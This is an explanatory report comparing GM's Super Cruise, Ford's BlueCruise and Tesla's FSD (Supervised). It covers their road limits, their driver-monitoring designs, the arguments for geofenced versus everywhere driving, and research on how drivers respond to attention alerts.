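# Hands-free driving on mapped highways compared with Tesla's supervised driving on any road: design and safety evidence

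## How the GM, Ford and Tesla systems work

General Motors (GM) sells Super Cruise, Ford sells BlueCruise, and Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised). All three are driver-assistance systems that steer, accelerate and brake a passenger car while the driver watches the road, and none makes the car autonomous. GM and Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel only on roads that appear in a digital map, while Tesla's system works on almost any road, including city streets.

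Tesla announced Autopilot, its older highway-oriented system, in 2014 and switched on automatic steering in customers' cars in 2015. Motor1's *Autopilot Vs Super Cruise Vs BlueCruise* gives 2014 as Autopilot's debut. GM introduced Super Cruise in 2017, at first only on the Cadillac CT6 sedan. In 2020 Tesla gave a small group of owners the first version of Full Self-Driving, which could also handle city streets. Ford launched BlueCruise in 2021 on the Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV.

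All three systems are in heavy use. GM (2026) counted one billion hands-free miles from nearly 750,000 vehicles by late April 2026. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers reached the same figure in the fall. Tesla reports more than 6.5 billion miles for FSD (Supervised), but that total includes every kind of road, while GM and Ford count only hands-free miles.

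### What Level 2 means for the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and US regulators use the same scale. Super Cruise, BlueCruise and FSD (Supervised) are all Level 2, or partial automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport crashes, gives the definition in its report on two fatal BlueCruise crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A Level 2 system controls steering and speed, while the driver is responsible for watching the surroundings, spotting hazards, noticing when the automation fails and taking over when it does.

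A car's automation level describes who is responsible for what, not how skilled the system is. Tesla argues in *Article 39*, a dossier it prepared to win European approval, that a car that can cross a city without help is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who supervises. The same label therefore covers a system that holds a lane on the freeway and one that turns left across traffic.

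The driver is still legally responsible for driving. Shortly before Super Cruise went on sale, the Los Angeles Times (2017) described the driver as responsible "functionally, and legally", and the makers' terms have not changed since. GM's slogan is *Hands-Free, Eyes On*. Tesla's advertising does more to suggest that drivers can stop watching the road, but its fine print still requires them to watch it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, pointed out that this requirement also applies to the 93-year-old in a Tesla advertisement.

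GM and Tesla have promised systems that would relieve the driver of that duty. GM plans to let drivers look away on certain mapped roads from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. Tesla told investors in October 2026 that customers' cars would get an unsupervised version of FSD the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). These would be different products from the current systems, with a different division of responsibility.

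### Super Cruise

Super Cruise depends on a map that GM makes in advance. Survey vehicles drive the road with lidar, which bounces light off its surroundings to build a three-dimensional picture, and GM sends the resulting map to its customers' cars. According to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026), the car works out its position down to the lane by comparing the map with what its own sensors detect. For those sensors, GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, a note for service technicians, lists a windshield camera that finds the lane markings, radar that finds other vehicles, and satellite positioning with real-time corrections.

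Switching on takes three steps on most models, which GM sets out in GM's *Super Cruise 101*:

1. The driver turns on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead.
2. The car checks that the road is on the map, that the lane markings are visible, that satellite positioning is working and that the driver is paying attention. If every check succeeds, a white symbol lights up.
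3. The driver presses the Super Cruise button. When a light bar on the steering wheel turns green, the car is steering and the driver may let go.

GM has shortened the activation routine on some newer vehicles. According to Chevrolet's *How to use Super Cruise*, one press in the 2027 Silverado pickup sets the speed and puts Super Cruise on standby, and hands-free steering starts automatically when the truck reaches a compatible road.

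Super Cruise's map works as a geofence, a software limit that lets the feature be activated only on listed roads. According to Consumer Reports, the list at launch held only divided highways with entrance and exit ramps. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues note in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* that model year 2021 cars could also use the feature on divided roads with at-grade junctions, where other roads meet the highway on the same level. In 2022 GM announced an extension to undivided state and federal routes, where only a painted line separates oncoming traffic. A later expansion added minor highways between smaller towns. Many current models can therefore use Super Cruise beyond freeways, though it is still commonly described as a freeway system.

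Super Cruise covered about 200,000 miles of road in the United States and Canada in 2021 and later 400,000, and GM then announced a plan to nearly double the network again. Chevrolet now gives a total of "more than 600,000 miles". The size of the original network is less clear. Cadillac says compatible roads have more than tripled since 2018, which would put the early network below roughly 200,000 miles if the comparison is with today's total, or nearer 130,000 if Cadillac was writing when the total was 400,000. Older models, including the Cadillac CT6, the first car with Super Cruise, cannot use the full network.

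The car must be on a listed road, but that alone is not enough. GM's *2018 CT6 Super Cruise (RPO UKL) Diagnostic Tips*, a bulletin for dealers' mechanics, lists when the first version would hand back control: half a kilometer before a freeway split, the end of a freeway, or an exit if the car was in the exit lane; after more than a kilometer in a tunnel; and in construction areas where the road no longer matched the map. Snow, heavy rain, sun glare and worn lane markings could also make it hand back control. That version would not work with a set speed above 85 mph.

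While the car steers, a small camera tracks the driver's head and eyes using infrared lamps, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Cadillac Adds Level 2 Highway Autonomy With Super Cruise*. If the driver seems to be looking elsewhere, the light bar flashes green. If that does not work, the bar flashes red, the seat vibrates or a chime sounds, and the car starts to coast until the driver takes the wheel. The last warning is a recorded voice telling the driver to steer. If the driver still does nothing, the car brakes gradually to a stop in its lane, and then an adviser from OnStar, GM's connected-car service, comes on the line. Super Cruise stays locked until the driver switches the car off and on again.

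Super Cruise rarely reaches the last stage, stopping the car in its lane. LeBlanc and colleagues followed 5,829 Super Cruise vehicles for ten months and 2.8 million hands-free miles. Super Cruise issued 248,883 takeover requests, for various reasons, and 19 of them ended with the car stopped in its lane. Those 19 requests all came at speeds below 45 mph.

Published figures differ on how long a driver can look away before the first flash. Before the launch, the Los Angeles Times put it at about 10 seconds. In a 2018 Consumer Reports comparison, Super Cruise warned the driver after 4 seconds and Autopilot after 24, according to The Truth About Cars' *Hands Off* (2018). The 4-second figure probably deserves more weight because it comes from a comparison of cars on sale, but it is eight years old. In OnStar's *Ask the experts*, a GM specialist says drivers get enough time to adjust the climate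 control or the radio, but should not text.

GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* also describes a monitor that counts how often a driver looks away within 30 seconds and alerts the driver after repeated short glances, even if no single glance is long. This may be a separate feature from Super Cruise. Chevrolet says Super Cruise cannot detect drowsiness.

GM has added Hands-On Steering Assist to some 2026 and 2027 models. It centers the car in its lane on most roads with visible markings, as long as the driver holds the wheel. These models can therefore steer automatically outside the geofence, but hands-free driving is still restricted to roads within it.

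### BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise follows the same basic design. It is unusually well documented because the NTSB examined the systems of two 2022 Mach-Es in detail after the fatal crashes. Those cars ran version 1.0 and Ford now sells version 1.4, so the figures below reliably describe the design but may not match every setting in a new car.

The 2022 Mach-E has five radar units, a forward camera behind the windshield, a map from an outside supplier, a sensor that measures the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and a camera on the steering column that faces the driver. BlueCruise will start only when the car is centered between visible markings on both sides of the lane and the driver is looking at the road ahead with hands on the wheel.

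Ford allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph on mapped limited-access highways it calls Blue Zones. If the driver presses the accelerator to go faster, the car switches to hands-required mode, which has no road restriction and a maximum cruise speed of 113 mph. In this mode, the car checks steering torque as well as gaze, and shows a first visual warning after 15 seconds without pressure on the wheel. Drivers whose subscription has lapsed keep a version of hands-required mode, since lane centering and adaptive cruise control still work without it.

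Ford's geofence prevents hands-free driving on ordinary roads, but drivers can still use Level 2 automation there with their hands on the wheel.

Ford's system treats a driver as distracted after they look away from the windshield for more than 5 continuous seconds. It first shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime if the driver is looking anywhere other than at the panel. A driver who is looking at the panel gets only the message at first, then the chime if they don't look up within 3 seconds. The system next uses a continuous sound and a vibration or similar physical cue. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph if it detects the lane lines and has no vehicle in front of it, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lines.

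The timer resets whenever the camera registers a forward glance, even one of 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could keep looking away for just under 5 seconds at a time, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, and never trigger an alert. Their eyes would be on the road about 4 percent of the time. Ford also did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or intoxication.

The map also limits hands-free mode only roughly. In the 2022 Mach-E, a work zone alone does not switch the mode off. A closed or narrowed lane usually does, but a lower speed limit has no effect unless the driver has turned on a separate cruise-control function that follows posted limits.

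Ford's network started at 100,000 miles of highway in North America, half of what GM offered at the time, according to Motor1. Dnistran's account of the billion-mile mark in December 2026 gives no newer total, but it does describe Ford's software updates. Version 1.2, in 2022, added hands-free lane changes and small shifts within the lane. Version 1.4, in 2024, stays engaged eight times longer than the original did, and it recently gained hands-free towing on the 2027 F-150 pickup. Ford has mostly improved how well BlueCruise handles a highway, whereas GM has put much of its effort into adding roads.

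### FSD (Supervised)

Unlike GM's and Ford's systems, Tesla's FSD (Supervised) has no list of approved roads. Eight cameras cover all sides of the car, and a Tesla-designed computer interprets the images. Satellite positioning and motion sensors help locate the car. The driver enters a destination, and the system follows the route through lane changes, merges, traffic lights, roundabouts and turns at intersections.

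The core of Tesla's system is a neural network, a program that learns its behavior from examples. Engineers train it on large numbers of clips of human driving instead of writing a rule for each situation. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the path it produces resembles the one a good driver took in the same place. In the car, the network takes in the camera images and continually works out a path to follow. Tesla calls this approach "end-to-end". Customers' cars supply data for training the next version, a process called fleet learning.

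Tesla says in its European dossier that using such a network is incompatible with traditional "rules-based, deterministic regulations", and it asks for exemptions. One exemption would let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected to keep up with traffic. In the latest version, drivers can choose among five driving styles, from "sloth" to "Mad Max", according to TechSpot.

FSD (Supervised) is a separate system from Autopilot, though the two are often confused. When BlueCruise came out in 2021, Autopilot was standard on every Tesla. It held the lane and the distance to the car ahead, and Tesla meant it mainly for highways. Full Self-Driving cost $10,000 more and added city streets, but only selected owners could use the most capable version. A crash on one system is therefore weak evidence about the other. Since October 2026, Tesla has sold FSD (Supervised) in Europe as Tesla Assisted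 Driving, while keeping the old name in the United States. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Germany had called the old name misleading.

In practice, Tesla stopped requiring hands on the wheel, starting in May 2024. Until then, the car inferred attention from steering torque, the small forces that a driver's hands put on the wheel, and repeatedly reminded anyone who let go for too long. In 2021, according to Motor1, Tesla was not using its cabin camera to monitor drivers. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v12.4* (2024) reports that version 12.4 of FSD removed the reminders for as long as the cabin camera could confirm that the driver was watching the road.

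The release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2* required enough light in the cabin, a clear view of the driver's eyes and arms, and no sunglasses. If any of these conditions was not met, the car went back to relying mainly on steering-wheel torque.

Tesla changed its written instructions later than its software, and unevenly. In April 2025, the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the US Model S manual still required hands on the wheel. By July 2026, the equivalent passage in the Model 3 manual for the Netherlands told drivers to stay attentive and be ready to take over, without mentioning hands. But in August 2026, the Mexican manual for Model S cars built from 2012 to 2020 still included the old rule. The requirement therefore has no single end date. Tesla appears to have stopped enforcing it in May 2024 for drivers the camera could see, and to have been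 removing it from its manuals gradually.

A Tesla driver can now keep both hands in their lap as long as the camera detects that they are looking ahead. If they look away, a warning appears, and looking back at once clears it. Tesla says the later stages adapt to the driving context and the driver's behavior, so it is hard to give a time limit comparable to Ford's 5 seconds. Repeated or continuous inattention results in a "strikeout", and enough strikeouts suspend the driver's access to the system. If the driver does not respond at all, the car displays "Take Over Immediately" and then slows to a stop.

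GM and Tesla differ on what the car may do while its driver is distracted. Super Cruise will not change lanes if it has detected inattention and is prompting the driver to take control. Tesla asked in its European dossier for permission to let FSD (Supervised) start maneuvers on its own regardless of the driver's detected state, even during a warning.

### Where the designs still differ

In 2018, GM's and Tesla's systems differed mainly in how they monitored the driver. GM used a camera to watch the driver's eyes and gave a warning after 4 seconds, while Tesla used a sensor in the steering column and gave a warning after 24. That difference has largely disappeared, though it still comes up in discussions of the two companies. GM, Ford and Tesla all now rely on gaze monitoring, although Tesla falls back on steering torque when its camera cannot see the driver properly. The systems now differ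 more in the roads where they can be used and in how each company releases new features.

GM surveys a road before it allows hands-free driving there, and it has often offered new road types and features only on particular models. Its engineers test each feature on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads with a test driver before customers get it. Ford adds features in numbered versions and limits hands-free driving to limited-access highways. Tesla sends new software over the air to cars that can already drive almost anywhere, and a retrained network can change how they behave on every road at once.

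Like Tesla, GM and Ford use data from customers' cars: GM to improve its models, and Ford to evaluate BlueCruise on Blue Zone roads. Tesla differs by letting ordinary owners supervise its software in nearly every setting while it is still improving.

| | Super Cruise | BlueCruise | FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted roads | Hands-free on more than 600,000 mapped miles, including undivided highways | Hands-free in Blue Zones only (100,000 miles at launch) | Almost any road, including city streets |
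| Use on other roads | Hands-on lane centering, on some 2026 and 2027 models | Hands-required mode, no road restriction | No separate mode needed |
| Driver monitoring | Infrared camera on head and eyes | Infrared camera on gaze; steering torque as well in hands-required mode | Cabin camera on gaze; steering torque when the camera's view is poor |
| First alert for looking away | 4 seconds in a 2018 comparison | 5 seconds (2022 Mach-E) | Varies with context and behavior |
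| If the driver never responds | Stops in its lane, OnStar calls, locked until restart | Slows to about 6 mph or stops | Slows to a stop |
| Sensors for the road | Camera, radar, precise satellite positioning, lidar-made map | Camera, radar, satellite positioning, detailed map | Eight cameras, satellite positioning, motion sensors |
| Release of new features | Road by road and often model by model, after company testing | Numbered versions, for highways | Frequent over-the-air updates to a system that already works on most roads |

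## The case for limiting the roads and the case for driving everywhere

GM and Tesla disagree about what driver assistance is for. Andrew Farah, who ran driver assistance at GM, told The Verge in 2023, "We do not view Super Cruise as a safety system." Hawkins reports in *Hands-free driving is becoming more popular* that Farah said GM had tested it as if it were one, but that the driver was still responsible for the safety of the car and its occupants.

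In *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that Autopilot, used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, and that delaying its release for fear of bad press or legal liability would therefore be "morally reprehensible".

Much of the disagreement about road limits comes from different views of what the systems are for. If Super Cruise is a convenience, GM gives up little by keeping it off a difficult road, but if Tesla's system prevents crashes, keeping it off the same road leads to more deaths.

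GM claims 545 million hands-free miles with "zero reported crashes attributed to the technology" (Ali, 2025, *GM's path to full autonomy*). This is weak evidence of safety because the driver is responsible for a Level 2 car, so a crash can happen with Super Cruise switched on without anyone attributing it to the system.

### The case for limits

Highways have fewer kinds of hazard. Hawkins notes that their traffic is more predictable, with fewer intersections, pedestrians and cyclists. Consistent with this, interstates had 0.57 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, compared with 1.19 for all roads, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) report *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026). The rate for non-interstate roads works out to about 1.4. Because people drove nearly all of those miles, the rates show that highways are safer for human drivers, but they don't show that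 any particular system can handle them.

The Drive argued for a geofence in an early comparison of Super Cruise and Autopilot, citing the death of Joshua Brown. Brown had switched on Autopilot on a highway where vehicles could turn across his path. A truck turned left in front of him, Autopilot failed to recognize it, and Brown did not step in. The original Super Cruise would not have switched on there, but GM has since extended it to highways with junctions, so this argument is weaker today.

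A map also gives the car a second source of information about the road. If the camera mistakes a seam in the pavement for a lane line, the map records where the lane runs, and a mismatch between the two is a reason to hand control back to the driver. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, agree that detailed maps leave less for the car's software to work out and make it more reliable. But a map records only fixed features, so it can't show a truck that stopped in the lane a minute ago.

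The last argument is that adding roads gradually exposes fewer people to a software fault, although it also delays any benefit. The harm from a fault depends on how many miles customers drive before the company finds and fixes it. Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD (Supervised) when Carscoops reported on the fleet in 2026. If an update to every car caused one extra crash per million miles, there would be about 29 extra crashes a day.

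GM describes its approach as "disciplined" and "step-by-step". Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told Fortune (2026) that safety, simulation, customer trust and work with regulators would determine how fast it moves. In March 2026, GM began testing its next system on limited-access highways in California and Michigan, with trained test drivers in a fleet that will grow to more than 200 vehicles.

GM may limit where Super Cruise works partly because city driving turned out to be hard, not only out of caution. It once planned a much broader system, Ultra Cruise, which would have handled 95 percent of driving on 2 million miles of road, including city streets. ABI Research's *General Motors Almost Doubles Super Cruise Coverage* reports that news of Ultra Cruise's cancellation broke at the start of 2024.

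### Why a more reliable system can make drivers less watchful

Every Level 2 system depends on the driver to catch its mistakes, and people are bad at this. Canellas and Haga (2020) say in *Unsafe At Any Level* that engineers have known since Paul Fitts's 1951 report on air traffic control that people can't keep up a monitoring task for long.

Canellas and Haga write that people who only watch gradually lose track of what is happening, so when they suddenly have to take over, they must first work out the situation. Canellas and Haga also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept what the machine is doing and stop looking for signs that it is wrong. They compare the driver to someone on a two-person team who has never seen the instructions, may have to finish the job without notice, and will take all the blame if the job goes wrong.

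Greater reliability can make this worse. A driver whose car drifts toward the shoulder every few miles learns to keep checking, but one whose car goes for months without a mistake finds nothing when they check and learns that a look at the phone has no consequences. The result is overreliance, where the driver trusts the system so much that they stop checking for what it misses. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, explained that such systems are hard to test because a car can drive safely for a year and then have one problem. A year without problems also leaves the driver badly prepared for that one.

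Better software makes the car safer only if the driver's attention falls by less than the software improves, because the number of crashes caused by system errors is the number of dangerous errors multiplied by the chance that the driver misses one. As an invented example, suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and the driver misses one in 10,000. That gives one crash per million miles. If engineers make errors ten times rarer but the driver relaxes and misses one in 1,000, the crash rate stays the same. If the driver misses one in 500, it doubles.

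None of this is unique to Tesla. The Drive's reviewer trusted Super Cruise more than Autopilot because it was so consistent on the roads it covers, and long highway drives are monotonous. Limiting the roads helps mainly by leaving the driver fewer kinds of error to catch. It may also give the driver more time to react, since a pedestrian in a city can step off the curb a second or two ahead of the car. However, a stationary object in a highway lane can also leave little time.

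Both companies have tried to keep drivers from trusting their systems too much. GM ran a public education campaign in 2023 on what Super Cruise can't do. Musk wrote that Tesla called Autopilot "beta" partly to make drivers less complacent. Neither measure seems likely to help much when a driver knows the rules but stops paying attention anyway. Gaze monitoring addresses inattention more directly, but its effectiveness has to be judged from experiments.

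Tesla reasonably replies that people driving manually also get distracted. Tesla argues in its European dossier that safety comes from the software and the driver together, so the combination can be safer than manual driving even if the software makes mistakes. The logic is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the combination is actually safer, or on which roads.

### The case for driving everywhere

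Most US road deaths do not happen on freeways. FHWA's *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2026) lists 39,254 deaths in 2024, including 4,878 on interstates and 1,569 on other freeways and expressways, together about 16 percent. The largest group, 11,801 deaths, was on other principal arterials, the major through roads that are not freeways. A system that worked only on freeways would leave more than four-fifths of road deaths unaffected, even if it were flawless and installed in every car.

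Where people die on the roads is the best argument for driving everywhere, even though FHWA's road classes don't exactly match any company's map and Super Cruise now covers some roads that are not freeways. But the location of deaths doesn't show whether automation would prevent them. A system could be safer than a human driver on freeways and more dangerous at intersections.

Tesla says its system is safer than manual driving on every class of road, but acknowledges that its comparison does not control for traffic, weather or time of day. In its dossier, Tesla objects to European rules on when and where drivers may use such systems, arguing that the rules discourage people from using something that would make them safer.

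Musk's original evidence was thin. He compared the national average of one death per 89 million miles with Autopilot's total mileage, which would soon be more than twice that. Over 178 million miles, drivers with average risk would be expected to have about two deaths, but by chance they would have one or none about 40 percent of the time. Autopilot was also meant mainly for highways, where death rates are lower. The moral argument also depends on the condition "when used correctly," and research on vigilance gives reason to doubt that people will use such a system correctly for long.

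Tesla's other main argument is about rare events, which engineers call the long tail. Each is very unusual, but together they make up a large part of the danger. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that nobody can write a rule for each one, so a network has to learn from many examples. Fleet learning supplies those examples, with a wider range from varied roads than from highways.

It is unclear how many miles this takes. In 2016 Musk expected regulators around the world to require about 6 billion miles before approving self-driving. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reports that by January 2026 he was saying safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Within months Tesla had passed 10.03 billion miles, 3.7 billion of them in cities, up from the 6.5 billion total in its European dossier. It still had no unsupervised version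 for general release. This suggests that total mileage is a poor guide to progress, though it doesn't refute Musk, who had called the mileage necessary, not sufficient.

Defenders of driving everywhere also point out that maps go out of date. The first Super Cruise received map updates every quarter, and The Drive worried that a road could change the day after an update, when a driver used to smooth performance would be least prepared. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that keeping detailed maps current is expensive. If the car's own sensors detect the mismatch, though, an old map only makes the system unavailable, which is a nuisance. An old map becomes dangerous when the sensors also miss the change.

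### Does fleet learning need drivers to switch the system on?

Tesla could collect data from its customers' cars without letting the software drive them, so fleet learning justifies a broad release only if it requires data from cars that are driving themselves.

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training the driving network in two stages. In the first, the network learns to copy human drivers from recordings of manual driving. In the second, engineers find situations that the network handles badly and train it further on those, using rare events from the fleet, simulated scenes and moments when a driver corrected the system. They reward the network for keeping larger safety margins and needing fewer corrections.

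Data on rare events can also come from manual driving. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, showed clips of unusual situations and said they came from manual driving. Software in the car picks out such moments, for instance by comparing what the network would have done with what the driver did, because a random sample of the fleet's driving is mostly dull highway miles. Tesla's simulator, which generates the video that the cameras would record after a given action, can learn from any driving, including bad driving.

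Local experience may matter less than Tesla's argument for breadth implies. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy said, as praise for the network, that the first version Tesla released in China had used no Chinese training data. But if a network can learn to drive in China from recordings made elsewhere, the case for having customers supervise it on every kind of road is weaker.

Recordings of manual driving can't contain examples of the system's own mistakes. A network can score well at predicting what people did in those recordings and still drive poorly, as Elluswamy acknowledged in 2025. One reason is that small errors add up and leave the car slightly out of position. Good drivers are rarely in that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Such problems appear when the software is driving. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the car passed too close to a person walking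 a dog at night and the driver intervened. Tesla then replayed the scene in simulation to check that newer software left more room.

Trained test drivers can find these mistakes too, but in far smaller numbers. If 200 test cars each drove 500 miles a day, they would cover 100,000 miles a day, a tiny fraction of what Tesla's customers drive. GM makes up some of the difference with simulation. Ali argues that even millions of miles on the road reveal too few dangerous events. Haq (2026), who runs vehicle autonomy at GM, says in *Building the driver of the future* that the company simulates about 100 years of driving every day, but he concedes that no simulator reproduces all the complexity of real roads.

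Haq now also makes a fleet-learning argument, describing 800 million hands-free miles as a "feedback loop" that speeds up GM's progress. In the early days of Super Cruise, according to The Drive, GM collected no driving data from customers' cars. But the 800 million miles were driven on mapped roads, so the data from them includes little about city intersections. Tesla's customers drove more than 700 million miles off the highway with FSD (Supervised) in North America in 2025 alone.

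Customers who use the system therefore help Tesla, mainly by letting it find the software's errors and measure how often they occur. That justifies some supervised driving in cities, but it doesn't show that Tesla needed to offer the system to nearly everyone on nearly every road. Pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to take part, also bear some of the risk.

### Counting all the crashes

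Whether breadth saves lives depends on all the driving that people do, not only the miles with the system engaged. For each type of road, the number of crashes is:

miles × [share engaged × engaged crash rate + (1 − share engaged) × manual crash rate]

Adding up the results for every type of road gives the total.

Suppose drivers cover ten million miles, half on highways and half in the city. On highways they have 1 crash per million miles when driving manually and 0.8 with assistance. In the city they have 4 per million with manual driving. The restrained system works only on highways, the broad one works everywhere, and drivers use each system wherever it works.

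| | Highway crashes | City crashes | Total | Crashes per million engaged miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 5 | 20 | 25 | – |
| Restrained system | 4 | 20 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Broad system, city rate of 3 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Broad system, city rate of 5 | 4 | 25 | 29 | 2.9 |

The restrained system looks safer per engaged mile in both cases because all its engaged miles are on highways. But the broad system results in five fewer crashes overall than the restrained one if its city rate is 3, and five more if its city rate is 5. They break even at 4, the manual rate. A low crash rate per engaged mile therefore measures the risk of driving with the system on, not whether the system reduces crashes overall.

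Limiting the system to highways also narrows the range of outcomes. In this example, a perfect highway system would still leave 20 crashes, while one that was worse than a person, with a rate of 1.2, would raise the total only to 26. GM's design limits the possible loss but rules out most of the possible benefit.

Real data are harder to interpret because the terms in the formula affect each other. Drivers may use the system on easy stretches and take over on hard ones, which makes the engaged rate look better and the manual rate look worse without preventing any crashes. They may drive more because driving has become less tiring. Canellas and Haga also warn that people lose skills they don't practice, which could raise the manual rate itself.

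### What each side should expect to see

If the case for limits is right, automation should do worse relative to a human driver as roads get more complicated. The comparison has to be with manual driving on the same kind of road, since city streets have more crashes anyway. Systems that drive on any road should also have crashes that geofenced ones mostly avoid, such as collisions with crossing traffic, and a faulty update should cause a sudden rise in crashes across the fleet.

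If the case for driving everywhere is right, drivers using Tesla's system in the city should crash less often than similar drivers without it on the same streets in the same conditions. Their crash rate should keep falling as its neural network trains on more data. Cars with a system that works on any road should have fewer crashes over all their miles, including those driven manually, while a highway-only system should barely change a car's overall crash record. Some crashes in hands-free systems should also happen where the road no longer matches the map.

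If the vigilance argument is right, drivers using either design will look away more as they get used to the system, and more still as it improves, unless the monitoring stops them. If it doesn't stop them, even cars on carefully mapped highways will sometimes hit things that an attentive driver would have avoided.

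## Tests and driver studies of whether eye tracking keeps attention on the road

Steering-torque sensors detect only that something is turning the wheel slightly. Gaze monitoring comes closer to measuring attention, although a driver can look straight at the road while thinking about something else.

Researchers have tried to fool both kinds of monitor, and have filmed or logged drivers using them for weeks. The main studies each used one car with one kind of monitor, so any comparison between monitors has to allow for differences in cars, roads and drivers.

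### Attempts to fool the monitors

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tested the safeguards of 14 systems for *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Engineers blocked the camera lens, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down or let go of the wheel. In hands-free systems, the driver also held a foam block the size of a phone. Ford came closest to passing these tests. Its cars gave an alert at once when engineers covered the lens or the face, but missed the foam block. Super Cruise scored "poor" for driver monitoring and "good" for attention reminders, and it was the only system to meet every requirement for handling a driver who never responds. Tesla's Autopilot and FSD both scored "poor" for monitoring, in software that predated a December 2023 recall. IIHS gave Super Cruise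 an overall rating of "marginal" and rated Ford's BlueCruise and both Tesla systems "poor". BlueCruise's rating suffered most from its score for safety features, a category that includes whether the system works with automatic emergency braking switched off.

Claims Journal reported that IIHS planned to test Tesla's updated software, but in January 2026 the IIHS ratings table still listed only the 2024 results. The table therefore had no grade for the versions of FSD that rely mainly on the cabin camera.

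Consumer Reports reached a different verdict on GM's Super Cruise, giving it 8 out of 10 for keeping the driver engaged, compared with 9 for Ford's BlueCruise and 3 for Tesla's Autopilot. *Ford's BlueCruise Remains CR's Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System* bases these scores on tests of 17 systems in 2022 and 2023. Autopilot let testers drive hands-free for about 30 seconds before its first audible alert, long enough to cover more than half a mile on a highway.

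Consumer Reports and IIHS probably disagree about Super Cruise partly because they use different criteria. Consumer Reports gave credit for a camera system that requires drivers to keep their eyes on the road and that they can't switch off. IIHS also wanted the car to check that the driver's hands were free to take the wheel. The NTSB sees such disagreements as a sign that there is no agreed standard for a safe Level 2 system.

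The NTSB also ran its own test on a Ford. Investigators had a driver hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel, first upright and then sideways, and look directly at it. Each time, the system recorded the driver's gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera sits on the steering column and can't detect an object between the top of the wheel and the glass, so the system couldn't distinguish looking at the phone from looking at traffic. It did correctly class the gaze as off the road when the driver looked just below the windshield.

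Timing rules matter as much as the sensor. Euro NCAP, the European program that gives new cars their safety ratings, sets these for a top score:

- The car must give an alert when the driver has looked away for more than 3 seconds.
- It must also detect repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds away in any 30.
- Only a 2-second look at the road resets that 10-second count.

The rules also cover phone use, including a phone held against the upper part of the steering wheel.

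At 70 mph a car travels about 300 feet in 3 seconds, and about 500 feet in the 5 seconds that Ford's 2022 system allows. The rule for resetting the timer makes a bigger difference than the time limit, so two cars with equally good cameras can require very different amounts of attention. Under Euro NCAP's rules, a driver trying to avoid alerts could look away for a total of almost 10 seconds in short glances, watch the road for 2 seconds and start again, which means watching the road at least a sixth of the time. In the 2022 Ford, about 4 percent of the time would be enough, because very brief glances at the road restart the timer, as they did for the driver in the fatal San Antonio crash.

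### What drivers do when the car checks the steering wheel

Most of the detailed research on driver behavior studied systems that used steering torque to monitor drivers. Gaspar and Carney filmed ten people who each commuted on a busy interstate in a Tesla Model S for a week, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) recorded 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic and coded where they looked and how they held the wheel before, during and after Autopilot use.

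Immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, they looked down and at the center screen over 18 percent more, according to *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. The NTSB cites both studies as evidence that drivers look away from the road for longer under partial automation.

Morando and colleagues observed the same drivers just before and after they engaged the system, so a difference between careful and careless drivers can't explain the result. When drivers chose to engage it might explain some of the result, because people tend to switch the system on when the road looks easy and might have looked around more then anyway.

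Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied what drivers learned over a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The 14 drivers had no experience of partial automation. At the time, Autopilot still used steering torque to check whether drivers were paying attention. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, or one every 3.2 miles.

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26 percent, while the rate of alerts that escalated further fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore an alert before it escalated. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second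 sooner after an alert ended.

The effect on where drivers looked is less clear. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, but glances at the center screen fell by 8. The drivers may have watched the road nearly as much as before and replaced one distraction with another. Mueller and colleagues coded behavior only around the alerts, so their figures don't describe whole trips.

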